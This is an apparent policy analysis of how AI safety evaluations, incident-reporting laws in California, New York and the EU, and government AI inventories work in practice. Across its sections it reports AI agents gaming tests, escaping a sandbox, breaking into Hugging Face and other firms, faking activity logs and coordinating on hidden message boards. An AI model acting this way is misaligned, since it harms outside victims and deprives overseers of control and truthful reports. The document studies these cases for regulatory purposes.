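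OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), also reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), the company says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

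### Behaviour in tests and in real use

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared how agents behaved in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. They looked at how the agents responded to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the evaluations, although it would be natural to assume that a model behaves better when it spots a safety test.

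Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's objective changed the success rate substantially, in one direction when the objective given was correct and in the other when it was wrong. The gap was also largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. For example, a model might mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and ignore a warning it would have heeded in real use.

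A smaller experiment points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with an extra line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. If Fable 5.2's rates held more widely, an inspector who announced the test would see about a fifth as much cheating as one who did not. That is far from certain, because peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative and picked the line that had looked most revealing in earlier work. The line also told the model what the benchmark measured, so it may have worked in the same way as the stated objectives in Hsu and Arnesen's study.

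Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, against real people uninvolved in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, which would prevent developers from using such reasoning to excuse a poor result.

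Good results are harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The newer models may be better trained, or they may recognise evaluations, and either would produce the same score.

The 96 per cent figure therefore means that the results need support from elsewhere before anyone uses them to predict behaviour in real use. It doesn't mean that 96 per cent of the results are wrong, or that the model behaves badly when nobody is testing it. The EU's Code of Practice requires this kind of support, which it calls external validity. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison is one source of it, and OpenAI is starting to track the gap directly. But such comparisons require records of real use, which regulators would have to get from the developer.

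A model's ability to recognise tests affects capability evaluations less, because the model cannot fake an ability it lacks. Test recognition matters in these evaluations only when the model fails, since it may have failed on purpose.

### Leaked answers and training to the test

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in material the model has seen. Suppose a model can answer half the questions in a field without having seen them, and 40 of the 200 questions on a test were in the model's training data. It gets those 40 right from memory and half of the other 160, so it scores 60 per cent instead of 50. Contamination alone would put the model over a legal threshold of 55 per cent.

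OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that several standard benchmarks had accidentally entered the training data, as *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* in Issues in Science and Technology recounts. Researchers found similar contamination in Meta's Llama 2. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), easy questions are more likely to leak than hard ones because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate.

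Answers can also reach a model during the test. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information on the web, where its answers have leaked through academic papers, blog posts and discussions of code. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers, which encryption had kept out of ordinary search results.

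A developer can train a model to a test that hasn't leaked by using similar tasks until the score rises, and the model may learn the format better than the skill. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether their training simply taught the models to game those benchmarks.

Contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, so the developer has strong reason to find and report it. The developer has much less reason to look for contamination in a test of good conduct, where it makes the model look safer. Regulators should therefore check conduct tests for contamination themselves, or pay someone independent to do it.

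### The UK's cyber ranges

A test can also fail because models have really improved. AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the institute then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, and that by December two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of them in every completed run.

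This range, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that they took five months to design, build and secure it. She also quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". She gives these figures for the three models:

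| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results describe what the models can do, not what customers could get them to do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) lists other limits. The network was smaller than a typical company's and had no security team on duty. An early configuration error also gave the models access to internal resources AISI had meant to block, though neither model obtained login credentials that way.

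### What a full score leaves out

Psychologists and teachers call it a ceiling effect when a test is too easy to tell the best performers apart. If a school fixes its high-jump bar at 1.2 metres and two pupils clear it every time, the teacher knows that both can jump 1.2 metres but not which of them could clear 1.8. When all the leading models reach a test's ceiling, researchers call the test saturated.

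The previous section's calculation for a model that always fails can also be applied to one that always succeeds. If a model succeeds in all 12 runs, the lowest success rate compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is about 78 per cent (the value of p for which p¹² = 0.05). For 11 successes in 11 runs, it is about 76 per cent. The true success rates of the two Astra models could lie anywhere between those figures and 100 per cent, so the number of successes cannot show which model is better at breaking into Zero Energy. More runs would narrow the range but wouldn't show how either model would do against a harder network.

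Time and cost are still informative. GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third of its predecessor's time and cost about 39 per cent as much, which matters because an attacker can repeat a cheaper attack more often. But both figures measure efficiency on one network, and a model could become faster at familiar kinds of attack without learning to defeat better defences.

Whether the ceiling is a problem depends on the rule. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if it can turn a high-level objective into a novel, complete attack on a hardened target. Evaluators only need to establish whether it can do this, and AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the threshold. But under the Code of Practice, a provider is exempt from outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as one that has already passed. If that comparison relied on a saturated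 range, two models would look equally capable even if one were far more capable than the other.

Esposito and Zhang describe the general problem with a formula for how well one test question separates the leading models:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the difficulty of the question, c is the capability of the leading models, and z is the question's exposure through leaks or targeted training, from 0 to 1. The function φ is highest when difficulty equals capability and falls on either side, because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, does not distinguish between them. A question with an exposure of 0.4 keeps 60 per cent of its power to distinguish between models. The validity of the whole test is the sum of these values, weighted by importance. In their model, the random error in a score is inversely proportional to validity, so it doubles if validity halves.

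Zero Energy went from too hard to too easy between one generation of OpenAI's models and the next. It would have been most informative about a model that solved it half the time, but there was no such model in between. Test designers usually cover a wider range of ability by mixing easy and hard items, but hard items are expensive. Esposito and Zhang assume that cost rises faster than difficulty because fewer experts can write harder questions, and they support this with data on more than a thousand professionals from a labour platform. They also expect private companies to spend too little on good tests, because most of the benefit goes to others. Language benchmarks went through the same cycle years earlier, with models reaching superhuman scores on SuperGLUE within eighteen months of its introduction.

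### METR's review of a company's risk report

Companies combine many such tests into a judgement about overall risk. Anthropic's August 2026 report concluded that, as of July, the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. METR, an independent evaluation group, published its assessment in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

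METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk.

Two arguments for safety help explain that doubt. One is that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, which becomes weaker as models become more capable. The other is that a model would not try, which depends heavily on alignment evaluations that the model may recognise as tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes, that models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. If any of these were true, the risk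 could rise while the test results stayed much the same.

The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing.

### The measurement trap

Some scholars think these failures have a common cause that better tests cannot remove. Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco, who wrote the essay in Issues in Science and Technology, start from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that once people know how they will be assessed, they work towards the measure and neglect its purpose. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, wrote software that detected emissions tests and altered the car's performance during them.

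Gasser and colleagues argue that AI makes this worse. Developers organise their work around benchmark results, which influence how they train the next model, so the measurement is part of the system it is supposed to check. Volkswagen needed engineers to plan the deception, whereas a model can adapt to test conditions without anyone telling it to. Gasser and colleagues think tests that have become too easy must be replaced with harder ones, but that this only gains time until the new tests also become too easy.

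One proposal is to govern by inquiry. A regulator would keep checking whether an evaluation's measurements can still be trusted, and would study why a test had failed before replacing it. It would use several measures that constrain one another instead of a single combined score, and evaluators with different incentives. Every major evaluation framework would have a sunset clause, so that a benchmark lapses unless someone confirms that it still works. A separate body would watch for warning signs, such as sudden saturation, or test scores that improve while real-world results do not.

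They cite the Hubble Space Telescope to show why the extra body matters. Its makers tested the main mirror before launch and approved it even though its shape was wrong, because their instruments were badly calibrated and nobody made an effective independent check. AI regulators may be in a similar position, since evaluators have focused on testing before release. A March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the essay summarises, found that methods for monitoring AI systems after release were still at an early stage.

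The essay exaggerates how directly models adapt when it says that they absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is going on. An ordinary evaluation does not change a model's parameters. Someone has to use the results, or similar tasks, in later training. A regulator can interrupt that process by keeping its questions secret, which is why Esposito and Zhang recommend protected pools of questions that experts keep renewing, with published procedures, independent governance and public funding. They distinguish between disclosing procedures, which strengthens a benchmark's validity, and disclosing questions, which weakens it.

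The essay also treats saturation as a sign that the system has learned the test, which may be true of a public quiz but doesn't fit Zero Energy. OpenAI's models solved that range the first time AISI tested them on it, and nothing suggests that they had practised on it. The range measured a real ability until it became too easy for the models. Hsu and Arnesen's finding also weakens the argument, because models that had learned to perform for safety tests should have done better in them than in real use.

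A more practical difficulty is that inquiry produces judgements, while a legal trigger needs a yes or a no. Cotra, who was not writing about the essay, argues that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. A company that disagrees with a number can ask for a second measurement. A panel's overall impression is much harder to challenge or for another panel to reproduce.

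METR's later work at Anthropic shows both sides of this. METR had far more access than in October, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it again agreed that the risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A benchmark score alone would hardly have revealed that a company's threshold was open to dispute. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Because of the redactions, the public cannot check most of the reasoning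 behind the published conclusion.

Sunset clauses would be easier to write into law than a general duty to inquire, but they need a supply of new tests. AISI spent five months on a range that lasted for one round of testing. If a benchmark expired before its replacement was ready, any duty that depended on it would have no trigger unless the law included an interim rule.

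## Deciding what counts as a reportable incident

An incident report describes what a model has already done, so weak elicitation or a model that recognises the test matters much less than it does for capability tests, which are meant to predict what a model might do. But someone still has to decide which events the law covers.

A legal definition of an incident sorts events into those that must be reported and those that need not be. It can cover an event that nobody needed to hear about, or leave out one that mattered. The company whose model was involved usually does the sorting, because it has the records. The regulator can therefore count the trivial reports it receives, but not the incidents that companies wrongly decided not to report.

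### Definitions in California, New York and the EU

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the parameter values that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, with its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, materialises and causes harm.
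- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only deception is reportable before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied a model's weights, its developer would not have to tell California until somebody was hurt. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

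The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents". These are events that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice sets a deadline for each kind of harm and also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, lists the deadlines.

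| | California | New York (from 2027) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Three kinds of actual harm, and deception that shows greater catastrophic risk | The same | The harms in the AI Act, and serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code |
| First report due | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harms |
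| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report the police or another suitable authority | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

California requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of the model. An initial report under the Code covers seven subjects, including the chain of events, the harm and the evidence of the model's involvement. The provider then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

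The EU has postponed a separate duty for providers of high-risk AI systems to report incidents to national authorities. According to the law firm Hunton, the European Commission's draft guidance on that duty lists misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of an incident or malfunction. These are common faults in software, so the duty to report depends almost entirely on whether serious harm follows.

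### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only route to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their test, and broke into it partly with stolen credentials. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions in a few hours.

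Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. METR later investigated with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board, 700 of them had joined the attack, and the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

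### Applying the Californian definition

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that the Act is not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. Neither remark identifies which requirement the break-in failed to meet, but the text of the Act narrows the possibilities.

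Nobody was killed or injured, which rules out reporting for stolen weights or loss of control. The Act's description of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. The remaining ground for reporting is deception. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), first published in Lawfare, goes through its elements.

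**Deceptive techniques.** The agents got around their developer's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. Arnold and Llerena consider this arguably deceptive, but the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's finding about the faked logs makes deception much more plausible, but it came out about two weeks after the hearing, so California's office answered without the best public evidence on deception.

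The law excludes incidents that occur during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing hacking ability in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. On this narrower reading, the exclusion does not apply. KQED reads it more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The narrower reading fits the law's words better. The choice of reading also affects other cases, because many of the break-ins that companies disclosed in 2026 happened during tests.

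Arnold and Llerena think the hardest element to satisfy is materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that can hack by itself could do more damage, but so could most models that improve on their predecessors. An event with limited financial loss and no injuries also falls far short of 50 deaths.

The office's answer is therefore defensible, but it depends heavily on the undefined word "materially". New York and Illinois would face the same question with a shorter deadline. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believes his earlier, vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in.

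### Applying the European definition

OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, though it was not clearly required to. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) say that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the attack, because none of the listed harms followed. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. In another Lawfare article, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

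The Code of Practice probably best explains OpenAI's decision to notify the Commission. OpenAI has signed the Code, which explicitly gives providers five days to report a serious breach, including a cyberattack. Notifying was also fairly low-risk, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public and, as act legal notes, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

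OpenAI's other decisions are consistent with a narrow reading of the duty. In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report about its agents' activity on RubyGems, an online software registry (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI also had not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv points out that the Hugging Face attack seems to be the most serious of the company's known incidents, so OpenAI may be reporting only incidents of similar severity.

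A later event could fall outside the EU's reporting duty if it caused none of the harms listed in the Act and was not clearly a cybersecurity breach. The visa applications described below might be an example. Sources also disagree about whether the Act applies during testing. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers say that the Act's research exemption covers testing. That would remove the duty in the setting where agents have most often escaped. Andrš (2026) takes the opposite view in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house fall outside the Act.

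The Commission is already testing how far its powers reach. Anthropic, whose model had broken into three outside organisations, and OpenAI both voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, Constantin reports in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the office was still questioning both companies in late November.

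### Whether two people would give the same answer

Published readings of the Hugging Face attack differ, which suggests that these definitions are not very reliable. KQED disagrees with Arnold and Llerena about California's exclusion for evaluations, and Fischer and Presta are less sure than Bastians and Herbosch that the EU's duty applied. This is weak evidence about the definitions in general, because commentators write about hard cases and most events are probably easier to classify.

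A better check would be to give several lawyers and engineers the same set of written case descriptions and compare their answers. The simple agreement rate would mislead here, because reportable events are rare. Suppose two lawyers each read 100 descriptions and each mark five as reportable, but only two of their choices coincide. They still agree on 94 of the 100 cases, because both put 92 in the "do not report" category. By chance alone they would agree on 90.5 per cent (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95). Using the κ formula for agreement beyond chance:

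κ = (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

That is far below Caban's proposed minimum of 0.80 for such decisions. A legislature could run this exercise on a draft definition before voting on it. The disagreements would show which words need clarifying, probably including "materially".

Some disagreement about what counts as a reportable incident comes from different views of what reporting is for, and a better-worded definition would not remove it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that published proposals have conflicting policy goals as well as different designs. A regulator who wants to punish negligence needs well-documented harm, while one who wants to learn how safeguards fail would rather hear about many small events.

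### When nobody yet knows how serious it is

A company that discovers a break-in seldom knows at first how bad it is. When KQED covered the Hugging Face attack in July, it was unclear whether the agents had taken customers' or partners' data. The answer could affect how the attack is classified under EU law, which protects personal data as a fundamental right.

How an incident is classified can also affect the reporting deadline. If an AI agent disables a hospital's computers, this might count under the Code as a disruption of critical infrastructure, with two days to report, a cybersecurity breach, with five, or the cause of a patient's death, with ten. A provider that does not yet know which of these has happened has to meet the shortest deadline to be safe.

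The Code makes this easier by letting a provider send what it knows and record what is missing. California also lets developers amend a report, but the first version must explain why the event qualifies. Arnold and Llerena object that this requirement comes too early. A developer often needs an investigation to tell whether a model deceived it or whether the public is at greater risk, and the purpose of reporting is to produce such information.

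Fischer and Presta recount that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents was responsible for a breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it took a month to tell the Australian government, and then did so by writing to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its own investigation. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where reporting quickly would interfere with stopping an incident, the law could require only a simple notice at first and the details after the company has resolved the incident.

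### What the model caused

Harm usually has several causes, and an AI model may be only one of them. The EU's phrase "directly or indirectly" covers long causal chains. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft guidance for high-risk systems starts the reporting period when a provider establishes a causal link or sees a reasonable likelihood of one. This stops providers from waiting for proof. But one provider may treat a 20 per cent chance as a reasonable likelihood while another waits for 60 per cent.

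The RubyGems dispute was about what the agents had done. Independent security researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A regulator could settle this only with detailed logs. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, and rules on which data developers must preserve.

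US federal agencies' definition also depends on who instructed the AI. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action.

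The same visible event can belong to different classes of incident. If an agent deletes a company's files, that is primarily a control incident if the agent acted on its own initiative, but not if it was following a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hid in something the agent read. To tell the two apart, an investigator must know everything the agent read before the deletion.

A Google case fits neither description neatly. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that during a cybersecurity test, a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies by finding information online and guessing credentials that it believed were within the scope of the test. Its operator had told it to hack, but had not told it to hack those companies. Most readers would probably call the break-ins uninstructed, but a company with a vague test brief could argue otherwise.

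### Near misses

If the sandbox had held, OpenAI's agents would have tried to escape and failed. The federal practices call such an event a near miss if it created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and they set up channels for sharing information about near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development similarly defines an "incident" as an event that led to harm and a "hazard" as an event that could plausibly have done so.

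California's definition has no category for near misses. Under the Code, providers include near-miss data in a serious incident report if they can reasonably assume that the near miss and the incident are connected. A near miss that never leads to a serious incident does not have to appear in any report.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once. Suppose agents try to get out of a company's sandboxes 100 times a year, and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance of a year without an escape is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. In such a year, a regulator would have no sign of a problem unless the company also reported attempts, which would give the regulator 100 cases to study. Aviation and other industries have long collected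 near-miss reports, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine safety-critical industries for lessons that could apply to AI.

Near misses are harder to define than harm, because someone has to judge what might have happened. An AI agent that tries once to get into a restricted system, fails and stops has arguably not come close to causing harm. The federal definition leaves that judgement to the company.

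Some events cause no appreciable harm but are more than near misses. In May and August 2026, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. Hoefer thinks this closely resembles a control incident under the federal definition. It would not meet California's injury requirements, and it isn't obvious that the agent deceived anyone by filling in the wrong form.

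### Noticing that something happened

A reporting deadline is of little use if the company doesn't know about the event. Hugging Face noticed the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. California's 15-day deadline starts at discovery, and the Code's deadlines start when a provider becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time to report.

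| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on RubyGems | May 2026 | Outside researchers published their findings in September |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Summer 2026 | Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI made the connection days later |
| Anthropic model's false tip to the Philadelphia police | July 2026 | Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October |

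The false police tip that Hoefer describes shows how little a shorter reporting deadline may achieve. Anthropic took about two months to notice the tip, then probably no more than a couple of weeks to notify the police. Cutting the deadline from California's 15 days to New York's 72 hours saves at most 12 days. In this case, a duty to monitor agents would have saved more time.

Even when a company knows about an incident, it may keep quiet. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had detected irregular activity as early as May, but the METR investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, and METR agreed not to examine how well the company responded. Fischer and Presta say that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about the Gemini break-ins, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

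Victims and other outsiders can fill part of the gap. California has an online portal where members of the public, as well as developers, can file confidential reports, as described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Hugging Face could have used the portal in July to report an attack by an unknown agent, but it could not have said whether a frontier model was involved.

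### Proposals and new federal practices

OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but after the attack they publicly called for SB 53 to be strengthened, according to Mission Local. GovAI, an outside research group, has made more detailed proposals. It wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would remove the dispute over tests. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious events and follow-up to ensure developers fix what went wrong. The EU does not require an outside investigation, so the regulator may have only the company's own explanation of a reported incident.

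Arnold and Llerena would judge events by the information they provide instead of the harm they cause. A company would report events that were unexpected, that revealed advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that exposed a failure of safety or security. The Hugging Face attack meets all three descriptions. Under this test, an event would also become less important to report once regulators understood it well. But a developer that had predicted an escape could argue that the escape was expected and taught it nothing new. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to refine the categories by rulemaking, so that they could correct such problems without a new statute.

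In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Days later, according to Hoefer, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting them. NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten practices the next day. One is to notify the government, and others cover monitoring, evidence and telling affected parties. All ten are voluntary, and Fischer and Presta find that no federal law clearly requires companies to report a breakout, so it is unclear what could happen to a company that ignored the Force. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 400 people, still lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities among the subjects that need work.

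California could give the federal practices legal force. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that chose to follow the designated document would then violate California law if it failed to comply. But if the federal definition is broader, few developers will have much reason to choose it.

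### Broad and narrow definitions

A narrow definition produces few reports, and those often describe events that are already widely known. If a model contributed to 50 deaths, for example, California would very likely find out without a report. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout had clearly met the definition by the end of November, so the first summary could leave out every break-in of 2026.

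A broad definition captures more of the important events, along with many trivial ones. Suppose a developer's agents do 10,000 unexpected things in a year, and the regulator needs to know about ten of them. A definition that covers all ten and 5 per cent of the rest would produce about 510 reports, of which only 2 per cent matter. At two hours per report, an analyst would need 1,020 hours to review them, a little over half a year's work. A definition that covers only one of the ten would produce one report, and the regulator would never hear about the other nine. On these invented figures, the extra work seems easily justified. It would be harder to justify if the definition covered half of all unexpected actions, because 5,000 reports would need five or six analysts for each developer, and they might overlook the ten that mattered.

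More reporting may also make companies less candid. Hoefer points out that a report of what failed and when the company knew would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. A company that fears a lawsuit may write vaguely or avoid investigating too closely. GovAI recommends trying safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and honestly. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law, but the exemption does not stop the state from using them against the developer.

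Much of the conflict comes from attaching the same duty to every reportable event. Arnold and Llerena propose a broad category of events that need only light reports and a narrow category that requires onerous disclosures, with periodic, anonymised summaries for some of the less urgent events. Under this scheme, the visa applications might be one line in a quarterly summary. The Hugging Face attack would require a short notice within days and a full account later, without anyone first having to decide whether the agents had been deceptive.

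## Listing the AI systems in use

A hospital can report that an AI system harmed a patient only if someone there knows that the hospital uses AI for that task. Testing, auditing or registering a system also requires someone to have identified it first. Several governments therefore require public bodies to keep an inventory of the AI systems they use or plan to use. Some official inventories have left out well-known systems, and California's first one was empty, even though making a list sounds much easier than measuring a dangerous capability.

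US federal rules gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to either apply minimum safeguards, such as testing before deployment, to each "high-impact" use of AI or end that use. If an agency leaves a use off its inventory, outsiders cannot easily check whether the safeguards are in place.

### Three decisions behind every entry

Whoever fills in an inventory has to decide whether a piece of software is AI, whether it is one system or several, and whether it is risky enough for stricter rules.

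The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, writes the instructions federal agencies follow when they report their AI systems. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) counts software that learns from data as AI, however simple the software is, and excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. A short formula fitted to past loan records can therefore count as AI, while a program with thousands of hand-written rules does not.

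California's inventory instead covers "automated decision systems", which can use AI or ordinary statistics. They must produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, that assists or replaces human judgement and materially affects people. A tool that drafts letters would normally belong on the federal list but not on California's.

Federal agencies count AI by "use case", which OMB defines as the "specific scenario" in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI for its work. California asks for a separate form for each high-risk system, according to the California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Neither rule specifies where one scenario or system ends and the next begins.

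Whether a system is classed as risky depends on how much it influences what happens to people. California's stricter category covers systems that assist or replace human decisions that have "a legal or similarly significant effect". The federal test is narrower. Under President Biden, agencies had to flag AI that controlled or significantly influenced outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. Since 2025, they have had to flag AI only if its output is "the principal basis" for a decision or action.

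### One chatbot, several totals

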